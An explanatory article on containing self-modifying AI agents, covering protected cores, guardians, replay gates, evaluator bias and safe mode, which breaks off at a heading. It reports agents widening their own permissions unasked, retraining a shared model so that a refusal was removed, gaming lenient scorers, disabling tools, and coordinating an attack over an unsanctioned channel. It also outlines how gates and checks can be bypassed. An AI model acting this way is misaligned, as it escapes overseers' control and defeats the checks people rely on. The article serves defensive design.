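# Safe modes, mediated interaction and emergency restore for self-modifying AI agents

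## What a self-modifying agent can change

A self-modifying AI agent uses a language model to carry out tasks and, while it works, can alter its own instructions, memory, tools, settings and program code, and in some cases the model itself. Researchers build such agents because a system that improves its own methods needs less hand-tuning by engineers. The same ability makes the agent harder to contain, because the running version may differ from the one people tested. Operators can limit the damage by restricting the agent to a few functions, checking what agents send each other, or stopping agents and restoring them to an earlier state. How well these measures work depends on what the agent can change and whether anyone can see and undo the change.

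### Model, harness, tools, memory, sandbox

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A model cannot open a file or send a message on its own, so engineers connect it to a second program, the harness. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) gives the harness two jobs: assembling the model's input, and carrying out the model's actions and observing the results.

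The harness combines the instructions, the task, a description of the available tools and some material from memory into one long text and sends it to the model. The model's reply contains a request, for example to run a command or edit a file. The harness runs the matching tool, adds the output to the text and calls the model again, and so on until the task is complete. Memory is whatever the harness saves from one task and feeds into a later one, usually as files or database entries. The agent normally works in a sandbox, an environment that limits the files, network and processes it can reach.

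Self-modification is any change an agent makes to its own instructions, memory, tools, settings, code or model that affects its later behaviour. A coding agent modifies itself when it edits a script that its own harness loads at every step, but not when it repairs a customer's website, though the two edits may look identical. Krentsel and colleagues point out that the harness is code stored in files, which a coding agent's ordinary tools can read and write. They sketch an agent that, while tracing a service outage, builds itself a diagnostic tool, changes the rule for which output reaches the model, and then continues tracing the outage. Any agent with a file editor and access to its own directory can therefore modify itself, whether or not anyone planned for that.

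### The layers, and how visible each change is

| Layer | A concrete change | How visible it is | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | The agent saves a note that a user dislikes warnings | The note is readable; its pull on later choices is not | Delete the note; summaries and decisions that drew on it remain |
| Instructions | The agent rewrites its role description from "cautious" to "decisive" | High: a comparison of two texts shows it | Restore the old file |
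| Tools and skills | The agent writes a log-search script and adds it to its toolset | Good, if someone reads the code | Remove the script; work already done with it stays |
| Settings and permissions | The agent adds a site to the list of addresses it may contact | One line, easy to read and easy to miss | Reset the line; data that has already left does not come back |
| Harness code | The agent changes which parts of its history reach the model | The edit is plain; its effect takes testing to find | Reinstall the old version, provided the repair path still works |
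| Choice of model | The agent changes the configuration line that names its model | High for the line, low for the differences in behaviour | Name the old model again, while it is still available |
| Model weights | The agent retrains its model and installs the result | A comparison shows that numbers changed, and little about what they do | Put back a saved copy of the old weights |

The modest-looking layers deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because stored records can change what an agent does without any change to its code. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents with lasting state and lists ways this happens. A remembered preference can silently set the default values of a tool call. A saved credential can open an account long after the user meant the access to lapse. A summary from months ago can outweigh fresh evidence because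 the memory search ranks it higher. The survey also finds that research concentrates on accumulating and retrieving state, with much less work on governing or recovering it, and describes rollback as the rarest capability.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tries to put numbers on the differences between layers. Each layer gets four values between 0 and 1: how often it changes (μ), how strongly it affects what comes after it (c), how reversible it is (r) and how observable (o). The difficulty of governing the layer is then

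g = μ · c · (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

where the 0.05 only keeps the result from exploding when a layer is almost invisible. An agent's written self-description scores 0.02, its memory 0.61 and its weights 0.90. The self-description changes most often of the three and still scores lowest, because anyone can read it and put it back. Tallam chose the values by judgement and says so; they illustrate the argument and measure nothing. The reversibility of 0.10 for weights also looks harsh for an operator who kept the old file, since copying it back restores the old model exactly. It fits better where nobody kept a copy, or where the agent's memory has meanwhile filled up with the new model's output.

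Tallam also ran a small experiment to test whether reverting a change to one layer also reverts the behaviour. The agent's original self-description stressed careful, bounded reasoning. Tallam replaced it with one that stressed speed and decisiveness, let the agent build up memory from users who rewarded quick, confident answers, then restored the original description but left the memory alone. A second model scored the agent's answers to five ambiguous tasks, such as whether to roll out a security patch on incomplete data. The untouched agent scored 2.0 for decisiveness, the edited agent 7.0, and the restored agent 5.4. About two thirds of the shift therefore remained after the restore: (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

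The evidence is thin, because the experiment used only five tasks and one judging model. It also lacked a comparison agent that kept its careful description throughout and met the same impatient users. Without that comparison, the decisiveness that remained after the restore could have come from the edited self-description influencing what the agent saved to memory, or from an accurate record of what the users liked. The distinction may not matter much to someone planning a repair, because restoring the instruction file alone did not bring back the agent's earlier behavior, whatever the cause.

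### Changes by design

The Gödel machine, an idea of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite helps. For practical systems such proofs are out of reach. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, put testing in the place of proof. Their system starts from one coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, around a model whose weights stay frozen. Each round goes as follows:

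1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. The parent's test logs go to a model, which proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which yields a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive; otherwise the system discards it.

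Over 80 rounds, performance on SWE-bench, a set of tasks that call for changes to existing software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better editing tools and better handling of long inputs. The scores come from models of that period and are now mainly of historical interest, but later systems have built on the loop.

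The hand-written procedure in the loop that turns test results into a proposal for the next change stayed fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent that solves the problem and a meta agent that can modify the whole program, including itself. The aim was to extend self-improvement beyond coding. In the older system, an agent that got better at coding also got better at modifying itself, because self-modification is coding, but an agent that gets better at reviewing papers doesn't gain that skill.

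In runs on coding, paper review, reward design for robots and the grading of mathematics solutions, the hyperagents developed persistent memory and performance tracking for themselves. These additions carried over to a new domain, as hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics were still effective at producing better agents for mathematics grading. In a comparison, nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred meta agent. The paper does not claim self-accelerating improvement. The models stayed frozen and the evaluation procedure stayed fixed. The method of choosing parents was also fixed in the main experiments, but an appendix gives early results from letting the system edit it.

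Both systems work in generations and test each variant before it can become a parent. Other designs omit this testing stage between versions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent as the first software agent to evolve at runtime, chiefly by changing its own tools during a task.

Some agents are also designed to change their own weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a framework in which a model writes its own training examples and the directions for applying them. A later preprint used no training. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a pool of mathematics problems and a workspace without training tools. Of eight reported sessions under one protocol, three ended in a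 submitted edit and five in a withdrawal. The best edit raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

### Changes nobody asked for

An agent can also alter itself as a side effect of an ordinary task. *Agents of Chaos*, an account of failures in agents with real tools, describes an agent that was under pressure to keep a matter confidential. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client entirely. This was a clumsy change at the level of tools and settings, and the agent did not robustly verify that the sensitive information was gone.

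Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security, studied self-modification at the level of model weights in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026). Two copies of one freely downloadable model ran on the same system. One powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that translated plain English into kelp, a query language the testers had invented. The application got 0% of the test queries right. The testers told the agent that users were receiving wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly, without mentioning training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training utilities and the deployment path for new models.

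The agent traced the fault to the shared model, fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small set of examples) and put the result into service. The retrained model then powered the application and every future instance of the coding agent. Retraining the existing model makes the result harder to inspect than swapping in another model would, because no published description of the retrained model exists. The headline of Collins (2026), *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, misleadingly suggests a swap.

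Irregular also showed two side effects of this kind of retraining. Sensitive information could end up in the new weights, and the model could then repeat it even after losing access to the source. Retraining also removed a refusal the model had learned earlier. Both effects spread to every service that ran on the shared model.

The testers put the weights, the training tools and the deployment path within the agent's reach, so the experiment does not measure how often this would happen at ordinary companies. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at training, though they completed the whole update less reliably. Irregular notes that training and deployment may each be legitimate engineering steps,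 but together they produce a lasting change that nobody separately authorised. The agent took no forbidden action, so a rule against forbidden actions would not have caught the change.

### Why testing plus a sandbox falls short

Ordinary software stays the same after engineers review, test and ship it, so their tests are still evidence of how it will behave next month. A self-modifying agent can change its own code after testing, so the same tests are evidence only about the version that was tested.

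A sandbox still helps. If the agent cannot alter the sandbox's boundaries and nothing inside can cause harm, the agent's changes to itself hardly matter. Useful agents rarely work under such conditions. Operators give them access to mailboxes, code repositories and passwords based on how they behaved in tests, and the agents keep that access even if their behaviour later changes. An agent that can edit the file listing its permissions can also change what it has access to.

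Ding and colleagues make a similar argument about memory. If an agent resets after every task, a designer can assess each episode separately by checking that the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised. An agent with lasting memory can pass both checks and still act on a poisoned note from a much earlier session. Krentsel and colleagues describe a more mechanical danger, which they call fate-sharing. If an agent repairs itself with the same code that it edits, one bad edit can disable both the agent and the means of diagnosing the fault. Their own system, Exo, therefore keeps the check on changes outside the agent's control.

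### Three measures

Three measures address these gaps at different moments. Their names are descriptive, and no standard fixes them.

In safe mode, an agent runs only the functions needed for diagnosis and repair. A failed check or an unexplained change triggers this mode before any harm occurs.

Mediated interaction means that all communication between agents passes through a mediator, a component that none of them controls. The mediator acts on each message while the agents work. The lack of a mediator mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face over a message board that *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes as unsanctioned.

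A restore-all, or panic restore, is an emergency procedure that stops a group of agents and returns all of them to earlier states after harm has occurred. It may have to cover more than the agent that made the harmful change. In Irregular's experiment, stopping the one agent that retrained the model would have left the retrained model running in every other service that used it.

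## The part the agent cannot edit, and the check on its changes

Safe modes, mediators and restore procedures are programs, and an agent that can rewrite programs may be able to rewrite these too. It could also delete the saved copies needed to restore it, or edit the setting that turns on safe mode so that it stays off. All three measures therefore need a protected core of storage, credentials and rules that the agent can use but cannot edit. The core also contains a guardian, a check that any change the agent makes to itself must pass before taking effect.

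Exo, which Krentsel and colleagues published in November 2026, is a useful example because its designers state in symbols what the core guarantees and list when that guarantee fails. They were concerned about fate-sharing, the risk that a bad edit disables both the agent and the means of repairing it. They were also concerned that an agent able to overwrite its own history, memory and work files could accidentally wipe them, including the evidence of which earlier edits failed, and might then repeat the same mistakes.

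### How Exo divides the agent

Exo's design is modeled on operating systems, where a kernel controls the machine and ordinary programs reach the hardware only through it. Exo's protected layer holds the full execution history, a store that keeps old versions of memory and other files, the credentials, the sandbox controls, and the guardian. Everything else belongs to an editable program called the executor, including the prompts, the tools, the rule for which parts of the history reach the model, and the procedure the agent uses to decide when to improve itself.

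An edit then goes through four steps:

1. The agent reads and changes the executor's source code, which Exo places inside the sandbox.
2. It requests a replacement through a special tool.
3. The guardian, which runs independently of the executor, builds the new version and tests it.
4. If the new version passes, it takes over the task in progress. If it fails, the old version carries on. The core records the request and the outcome either way.

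The protected layer is minimal in the number of jobs it does, but less so in size. Exo's core runtime, which includes the protected mechanisms, has about 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1,000 for the executor the agent starts with. Because the agent cannot repair the protected part, people have to get it right.

### The state and the two rules

Krentsel and colleagues describe the agent at step t by three things:

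sₜ = (dₜ, eₜ, πₜ)

Here d is the durable data, which covers history, memory and finished work. The environment, e, consists of the files, installed software and running processes in the sandbox. The last item, π, is the active program: the version of the executor now running, with its configuration. The agent chooses an operation a, and the protected core, written K, carries it out:

sₜ₊₁ = K(sₜ, aₜ)

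An operation can update data, act in the sandbox or request a new program. The agent chooses the operation but cannot change how K handles storage and replacement.

Two rules bind K. The storage rule concerns H(d), the part of the data that records messages, tool calls with their results, and program replacements:

H(dₜ) ≼ H(dₜ₊₁)

The symbol ≼ means "is a beginning of". The history at each step must be a beginning of the history at the next step, so new entries go at the end and old ones stay unchanged. Memory and work files may change, as long as the core keeps the earlier versions.

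The replacement rule brings in the guardian, G, which looks at the current state and a proposed program π′ and returns 1 or 0:

πₜ₊₁ = π′ if G(sₜ, π′) = 1, and πₜ otherwise

The old program stays in place unless the guardian accepts the new one. A replacement adds an entry to the history but otherwise leaves the data and the sandbox unchanged.

The second rule also has a gap, because the guardian acts only on requests to replace π. An agent can change d by writing a misleading note into its memory, or e by leaving a script in the sandbox, without the guardian checking either change. In Tallam's small experiment, most of a behavioural shift remained after the instruction file was repaired, which suggests that this gap matters. The storage rule does at least preserve the earlier version of the memory, so someone can later find the note and see what it replaced.

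### The proof and what it assumes

Krentsel and colleagues prove by induction that the history survives any edits the agent makes, in any order. A proof by induction shows that a statement is true at the start and that every step keeps it true.

1. At the start, the stored data satisfy the storage rule. This is an assumption.
2. Suppose the rule holds after step t. The next operation goes through K, and K permits only operations that keep old entries and old versions. The rule therefore holds after step t + 1, even if the operation replaced the program.
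3. Repeating step 2 covers any finite number of operations.

The same reasoning applies to the guardian. If the guardian accepts only programs that have some property C, and the first program has C, then every later program has C when it is installed.

The result does not depend on how the agent chooses its edits, so it holds even for a badly confused agent. But the proof is only three lines long because it assumes nearly everything it needs, and a real installation can break each of those assumptions.

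The most important requirement is complete mediation, which means that every operation that touches protected data must go through K. Direct access to the storage violates this requirement, and so does an administrator's unrestricted power to delete. Exo comes with a broadly writable configuration for developers that does not enforce these restrictions, so the guarantee does not hold when Exo runs in that configuration.

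The proof also does not guarantee progress. A program that hangs breaks neither rule, since the history is intact and no bad replacement has gone through, but the agent does no work. Recovery requires an outside authority that can stop the hung program and start a fallback. Exo keeps credentials out of the sandbox's files, but they can still reach the model's input if an authorised tool reads them.

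### A check with a way round it

Mediation can fail during an ordinary task. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) studied Dispach, a system that gives every agent a tool for changing its own configuration file. One incident prompted the study. A user requested a new file, but the agent lacked write access to the home directory. Without being asked to widen its permissions, the agent added that directory to its own list of permitted locations and then created the file.

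Hossain and Mahmud responded by letting the agent change what it can do, such as which tools are on, but not where it can write, who can message it, which network address it listens on, how callers prove who they are, or the rules that block risky actions. They enforced this in the configuration tool's code. The tool rejects a protected change even when the owner requests it in conversation, because it cannot distinguish the owner from a stranger messaging through some channel. An owner who wants wider limits has to edit the configuration file by hand.

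They compared this check with the simpler option of instructing the agent not to make the changes. Half of the requests in the table named a protected setting. The other half gave only a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, and changing a protected setting was the most direct way to achieve it. The model was GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Protection | Protected changes saved, goal described | Protected changes saved, setting named |
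|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Instructions that list the settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Instructions that list the forbidden effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Check in the tool | 0 of 36 (3 attempted) | 0 of 36 (23 attempted) |

Each written prohibition stopped only the requests that shared its vocabulary. The experiment used only six wordings of each kind of request, so the exact rates mean little, but the pattern held in both runs.

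The check let through 0 of 167 protected changes across all its main tests, which included a second, much smaller model, while the models attempted 65. Hossain and Mahmud put more weight on the 65 than on the zero, because the zero follows from the code, while the attempts show that the check had something to stop. In another of their evaluations, a safeguard against malicious web pages also recorded 0 harmful actions on 6 pages, but the models had attempted none, so the safeguard had nothing to block.

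The check covers only one tool. An agent with a shell, a tool for running arbitrary commands, can edit the configuration file directly. The agent is allowed to turn on the shell itself, and in the public release a newly enabled tool can work without a restart. Hossain and Mahmud acknowledge this limit and say that anyone who relies on the check must not give the agent a shell. A coding agent can hardly work without one, so a system like Exo has to keep its protected storage outside anything the agent's shell can reach.

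### What self-editing gained

Published evidence suggests that the main reason to run such an agent is lower cost. Krentsel and colleagues tested Exo on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications with tasks such as working out what roommates have paid each other. The agent practised on 50 scenarios, receiving a grader's verdict after each, and then attempted 100 new variants of them without feedback. The comparison agent started with the same program but could not edit it.

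Both agents passed 96.9% of the new tasks. Model fees were 14.1 cents per task for Exo and 35.9 cents for the comparison agent, a saving of 61%. With the cost of practice included, the saving was 43%. Average time per task fell by 13%.

These numbers came from ordinary edits. The agent wrote a tool that fetched the documentation for several applications in one call. It also moved its changing task list out of the fixed part of the prompt, which let the model provider reuse more text it had already processed. A human reviewer could have read and approved either change quickly.

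The savings depend on repetition and a capable model. In an online game where the agent had to complete as many different quests as possible, little carried over from one quest to the next, and Exo cost more per point than two ordinary harnesses. With the older and weaker GPT-5 mini, the agent made few edits, did not reuse the tools it built, and saved almost nothing.

None of this tests the guardian. Exo's default guardian checks only that the new code builds, so the property C in the proof means only that the program compiled. A program that compiles can still fail to follow its instructions or send files to the wrong place. In the AppWorld runs, the grader's feedback provided an outside test of the agent's behaviour while it was editing itself. Most workplaces have no such grader. Krentsel and colleagues leave better guardians to future work, with suggestions including a second model that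 reads the new code, trials in a copy of the environment, and approval by a person.

### From "it builds" to "it still works"

A test run is a modest improvement on a build check. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a system that runs each modified harness against a dummy environment, with scripted replies in place of a real model. This catches faults that a build check misses, such as an edit that breaks the way the harness calls its tools. Otherwise, the general error handler can hide such a fault, and a whole generation of variants then scores zero for no visible reason.

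If the agent can edit the tests used in a rehearsal, the easiest way for it to pass a failing test is to delete it. The system therefore checks that every named test in the parent version still exists in the child. That check alone would still let an agent keep a test's name but empty its contents. *RegenHarness* (2026), which deals with robots, is stricter and forbids the component that proposes updates from weakening the acceptance rule or the safety interlocks.

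A rehearsal shows that the agent runs, but not whether it does its job as well as before. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardian, called the gate, that checks this. The only part of itself the agent can change is a set of written rules that it consults while working. A separate service scores each turn of the agent's work. When a score stalls or drops and a closer check confirms a failure, the system saves the session and posts a notice. The agent reads it and writes a rule meant to prevent the failure, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action". The rule applies provisionally while the gate tests it.

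The test is a replay. The gate reruns up to three saved failures of the same kind and up to two protected cases, which are sessions with good scores worth preserving, all with the new rule in force. Let Δ be the score in the replay minus the original score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate admits the rule if

- Δ ≥ 0.05 on the target measure in at least one of the failures, and
- Δ > −0.05 on every measure in every replayed case.

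A drop of 0.05 or more anywhere rejects the rule, however much it helps elsewhere.

Tayebati and colleagues ran 16 pairs of experiments. Both runs in a pair used the same agent, model and tasks, but only one used the self-healing system. The tasks came from AppWorld, Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and τ²-bench (customer service for an airline and a shop). The gate rejected 383 rules after replay. Of these, 211 (55%) had improved the failure they were written for but damaged something that had worked, and the other 172 had improved nothing. The gate admitted another 420 rules after replay. If it had checked only the target failure, it would have admitted 631 rules, a third of which damaged something else.

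The finding is a strong reason to test more than the target, but the figure of 211 needs two qualifications. First, "something that had worked" has a narrow meaning here. The system saves a session only when some part of it fails, so a protected success is a good score on one measure in a session that went wrong on another. Second, chance could have produced part of the number. Agents behave differently from run to run, and each rule is tested on up to five replayed sessions scored on at least four measures, so a full test has at least 20 scores that could fall by 0.05. Even with no new rule, the low scores in saved sessions would often rise on a second try, and the high ones would often fall. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often repeated replays lead to the same verdict. The figure could also be too low, because two protected cases per test is a small sample and the gate must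 have missed some damage.

The agents with the self-healing system had higher average task scores in all 16 pairs, but the difference exceeded statistical noise in only two. On AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Terra, the largest comparison, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. That agent completed 1.8% of tasks outright on the first try without the system and 5.4% with it, while Exo's comparison agent, which ran on another GPT-5.6 model, completed 96.9%. Whether the gate would help an agent that already works well is an open question.

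The experiment also lacked a comparison in which the agent writes the same kinds of rules and the system admits them untested, which would isolate the gate's effect. Tayebati and colleagues name this as the main gap. The gains could come from the notices and the rules, with the gate contributing little. Total spending also rose by 72%, and runs took between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

### When replay is impossible

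Some tasks do not allow a replay. On Terminal-Bench, testing one rule would have meant rebuilding and rerunning the whole task environment. In such cases, the gate uses a forward trial instead. It keeps the rule in force for the next three sessions and admits the rule if the original failure stops or its frequency falls by at least 0.05.

The forward trial is much weaker than a replay because its three sessions involve different tasks, so a run of easy tasks looks like an improvement. It also has no protected cases, so it cannot detect damage elsewhere. If the system has no earlier record of how often the failure occurred, it assumes a rate of 100%. One clean session out of three then lowers the rate to 67%, and the rule passes. All 70 rules proposed on Terminal-Bench passed.

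Terminal-Bench resembles much real work in this respect. When an agent sends emails or changes a live database, nobody can rerun the session, and the gate is weakest for sessions like these.

Tayebati and colleagues also assume that the agent is not working against them. It cannot edit the scoring service, the gate, the saved cases or the record of admitted rules, much as in Exo. But they do not defend against an agent that stores its changes elsewhere, manipulates the scores, or writes a rule whose harm the measures do not show, all of which an agent that resists containment would try.

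### Small losses that add up

A gate that examines one change at a time can approve a long series of changes that together make the agent worse. In one AppWorld run, which used GPT-5.6 Luna, the self-healing system led by 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks but trailed by 0.016 in the last. Meanwhile, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, all of which had passed the gate. The extra text may have diluted the agent's attention, or the rules may have contradicted each other, but the data are not enough to tell which.

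The gate in *HarnessX* (2026) rejected any edit that broke even one task the agent had already solved. Five edits of the same type passed this check, but the sixth caused a 14% drop, which the paper attributes to interactions that had built up unnoticed over the previous five.

If a gate compares each new version only with its immediate predecessor, small losses can add up. A gate that allows a loss of 0.04 per change could let the agent lose 0.4 over ten changes. One remedy is to also compare each version with a fixed older version, which keeps the total permitted loss at 0.04.

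Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, works this out formally, including what happens when the reference itself becomes outdated. Changing the reference requires its own test, with its own tolerance ρ. If the tolerance for ordinary changes is ε, then the total loss on a protected skill, measured against the very first reference, is at most

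ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ

after k changes of reference. The bound holds only for skills that someone thought to measure, and only while the tasks stay the same in kind. It does turn slow decline into a quantity that an operator can set in advance.

### When the scores are wrong

Every gate of this kind relies on an evaluator, the program or model that does the scoring, and evaluators make mistakes. In the self-healing experiments, the judge models marked the agent down for using the system's own diagnostic tools. This complaint appeared in 14% of the explanations sampled, until Tayebati and colleagues changed the judges' instructions. An evaluator that scores too generously is more dangerous for a gate than one that scores too harshly, particularly if an agent's edits happen to make its output look better without improving it.

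Lonkar proposes to measure the generosity and subtract it. The procedure begins by freezing the candidate, so that it cannot change during the test. The everyday evaluator then scores the candidate and the version it would replace on n fresh tasks, which gives an average difference d̄. On m other tasks, both the everyday evaluator and a more trustworthy one, such as a panel of human graders, score the same two versions. The average amount by which the everyday evaluator overstates the difference is w̄. The gate then works with a cautious estimate of the true improvement:

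L = (d̄ − √(2 ln(1/q) / n)) − (w̄ + √(8 ln(1/q) / m))

The two square roots are safety margins for chance, which shrink as the samples grow, and q is the risk of error allowed for each margin. The gate accepts the candidate if L reaches a required improvement on at least one main goal, no protected skill falls by more than its tolerance, and the candidate meets hard requirements, such as limits on permissions, regardless of its scores. The method makes q smaller for each new candidate, which keeps the total risk below 5% however many the agent proposes. An accepted candidate must then pass a limited live trial before it becomes permanent.

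Lonkar tested the idea in a simulation without a real agent. Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns had ten candidates. Good candidates improved the true score by 0.25, bad ones lowered it by 0.10, and the gate required an improvement of 0.05. When the evaluator overstated improvements by 0.25, a gate that used the uncorrected scores accepted at least one bad candidate in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns, while the corrected gate accepted no bad candidates.

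The result follows from the chosen numbers, which makes it less dramatic than it looks. A bad candidate with a true effect of −0.10 and a bonus of 0.25 appears to gain 0.15, which is well above the threshold. With a bonus of 0.10 it appears to gain nothing, and in that condition the uncorrected gate made no mistakes either. The simulation confirms that the correction works as derived, but it does not measure how biased real evaluators are.

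Lonkar ran the corrected method with a calibration sample that did not resemble the real test. The sample showed a bias of 0.05 when the true bias was 0.25, and the gate accepted a bad candidate in all 3,000 campaigns. The correction offers no protection if the tasks used to measure the evaluator's bias differ from those where the agent will benefit from it.

The method is also expensive. For a fairly typical setting, Lonkar calculates that testing the first candidate takes 84,564 observations and testing the hundredth takes 231,929. At Exo's AppWorld price of 14 cents a task, running both versions once on 84,564 tasks to test a single change would cost about $24,000. These are worst-case figures and better statistics would lower them, but an agent that edits itself several times an hour won't have every change tested this way. Realistically, the method would suit rare, important changes,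 with a cheaper check for the rest.

Fixed mechanical checks are easy to run and can supplement a model's review. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system for revising prompts in which a model audits each change, but a change that fails any of four simple tests is rejected even if the auditor accepts it. The tests limit the number of added examples and the number of edits, search new text for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still produces output in the agreed form.

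### Keeping the test hidden

Fresh tasks matter because an agent that sees the test can fit itself to it. In practice, designers disagree about how much of the test the agent may see. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) presents OpsHarness, a system for diagnosing software faults. It tries each change on a copy of the harness. The change must first do better on the cases that inspired it, then do no worse on a separate set that the system redraws before every round. If the change fails, the system hands the failing cases back to the component that writes the changes, for up to three rounds. This is efficient, but by Lonkar's standard the set is no longer fresh once that component has seen failing cases from it, so the revised change needs a new set.

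*Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) applies the same approach to model weights and withholds more from the model. The model writes programs that edit its own weights, and a fixed grading program decides which edits to keep, using 500 problems that the model never reads. In later sessions, the model does see each earlier candidate's score and the identification numbers of the problems that candidate fixed or broke. This leaks a little information every round, though far less than showing the model the problems would.

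Hiding the questions does not help if the scoring program has a loophole, since the loophole works on hidden questions too. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) frankly describes this problem. The Infinity Machine is an agent system for research problems whose answers a program can check. It has the same division as Exo, under different names. The "kernel" holds the scoring programs, hidden tests, budget and gate, and the "genome" holds the prompts, tools, skills and procedures that the system may change.

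A change to the genome has to meet these conditions:

- It touches at most 12 files, all within the genome, and leaves every kernel file identical to the last byte.
- Performance falls by no more than 0.03 on either the visible or the hidden tasks.
- The new version costs at most 1.5 times as much to run.
- If the gain exceeds 0.3, the system sets the change aside for a person to review.

The last condition is useful because a very large gain is more likely to come from a broken or exploited test than from a breakthrough, and the rule has no drawback in the normal case. The gate has hardly been used so far. In the one full trial that Ganesan reports, the system proposed adding four lessons drawn from its earlier runs. The score on visible tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and the score on hidden tasks stayed at 1.000, but the cost doubled and the gate rejected the change. All the research results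 came from the unmodified version.

The scoring programs for the research problems were less robust. Agents exploited lenient ones four times, usually within a single round. One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that adds ten-digit numbers, measured by its number of adjustable values. Within two and a half minutes, an agent claimed a network with only one. A strict count gave five, but the agent had written the other four into the program as constants, which the scorer did not count. In another task, a search for planets in telescope data, an agent noticed that the scorer did not limit claims based on one or two dips in a star's light, and submitted 279 such claims. Ganesan writes that the hidden tests were only as good as the scoring programs behind them, and that two of the programs were exploitable for a full iteration before he fixed them. In two of the four cases,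 the agents had described the loophole in their own notes or reports, so reading those would have been an easy way to catch it.

These agents gamed the scores of research problems, and none attacked the gate on self-modification. But that gate also uses task scores, so a change that taught the agent to exploit a scorer would count as an improvement.

Ganesan also describes a fault that did not involve gaming. In a fully automated run, an agent chose its own problem, reducing the number of comparisons needed to sort 31 inputs, and wrote the scoring program for it. The agent entered the scale backwards, so a design with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. The kernel tested the scorer on known cases, a second agent attacked it with 23 invalid solutions, and a third checked the final answer independently. All three checks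 confirmed that the scorer recognised valid solutions, but none tested whether it gave better solutions higher scores.

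## Safe mode and isolation flags

A guardian can approve a harmful change, and a memory or leftover script that no guardian examined can also make an agent go wrong. To limit further harm, safe mode restricts the agent to diagnosis and repair until someone outside it restores normal operation. An isolation flag is a stored setting that signals the surrounding system to confine an agent, for example by cutting off its network. Entering safe mode usually means setting several such flags. A flag has no effect unless some component acts on it, and in 2026 models from at least four AI companies broke into real organisations during tests that should have had no internet access.

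### Computers and spacecraft

If a faulty driver or extension keeps a personal computer from starting properly, the user can start it in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of the operating system. The machine is then of little use for ordinary work, but the user can find and remove the faulty part. Windows leaves the network off in safe mode unless the user asks for it, while macOS keeps it on. Older versions of Windows also came with a Recovery Console, a small separate system that shared no configuration with the main one, so damaged settings could not interfere with the repair.

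A spacecraft has to enter safe mode without help. When a reading goes far outside its normal range, the onboard computer switches off the scientific instruments and everything else it can spare, turns the solar panels towards the Sun, keeps the heating and the radio receiver running, and waits for commands from Earth. Engineers then download the diagnostic data and switch the systems back on in sequence. This usually takes a few hours to a few weeks, but the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, which entered safe mode on August 26, 2009, for the fourth time that year, stayed in it until December 8.

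Some faults produce no alarming reading. If the radio receiver fails, everything else on board can look normal while no command gets through. Spacecraft therefore carry a command-loss timer, a software clock that restarts whenever a command arrives. If t is the present time, c the time of the last command and T the limit, the timer runs out when

t − c > T

The onboard computer then treats the receiver as failed and switches to backup radio equipment, enters safe mode, or does both. Because the timer needs no message, it still works when communication has failed and a stop command cannot get through.

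Safe mode can also do harm if it interrupts a critical step. Engineers suppressed it on the Cassini probe while it braked into orbit around Saturn, because a failure at that point would have lost them most of the mission anyway. Similarly, stopping an agent halfway through a database migration may leave the data in a worse state than finishing would. Designers may want to exempt such steps, but the protected core should grant each exemption and limit its duration, because an agent that could exempt its own work could keep itself out of safe mode indefinitely.

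### Sandbox, shutdown and pause

A sandbox limits an agent at all times, including when the agent is working well. Safe mode is a temporary state with much narrower limits, and the agent normally stays in its sandbox while safe mode is on.

Safe mode keeps enough running for someone to find the fault and fix it. A shutdown stops further actions by ending the agent's processes, but it erases whatever they held in working memory, and the agent loads the same faulty files when someone restarts it. A pause freezes the processes and preserves that evidence, but the agent keeps its credentials and resumes with the fault intact.

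### A safe mode for an agent

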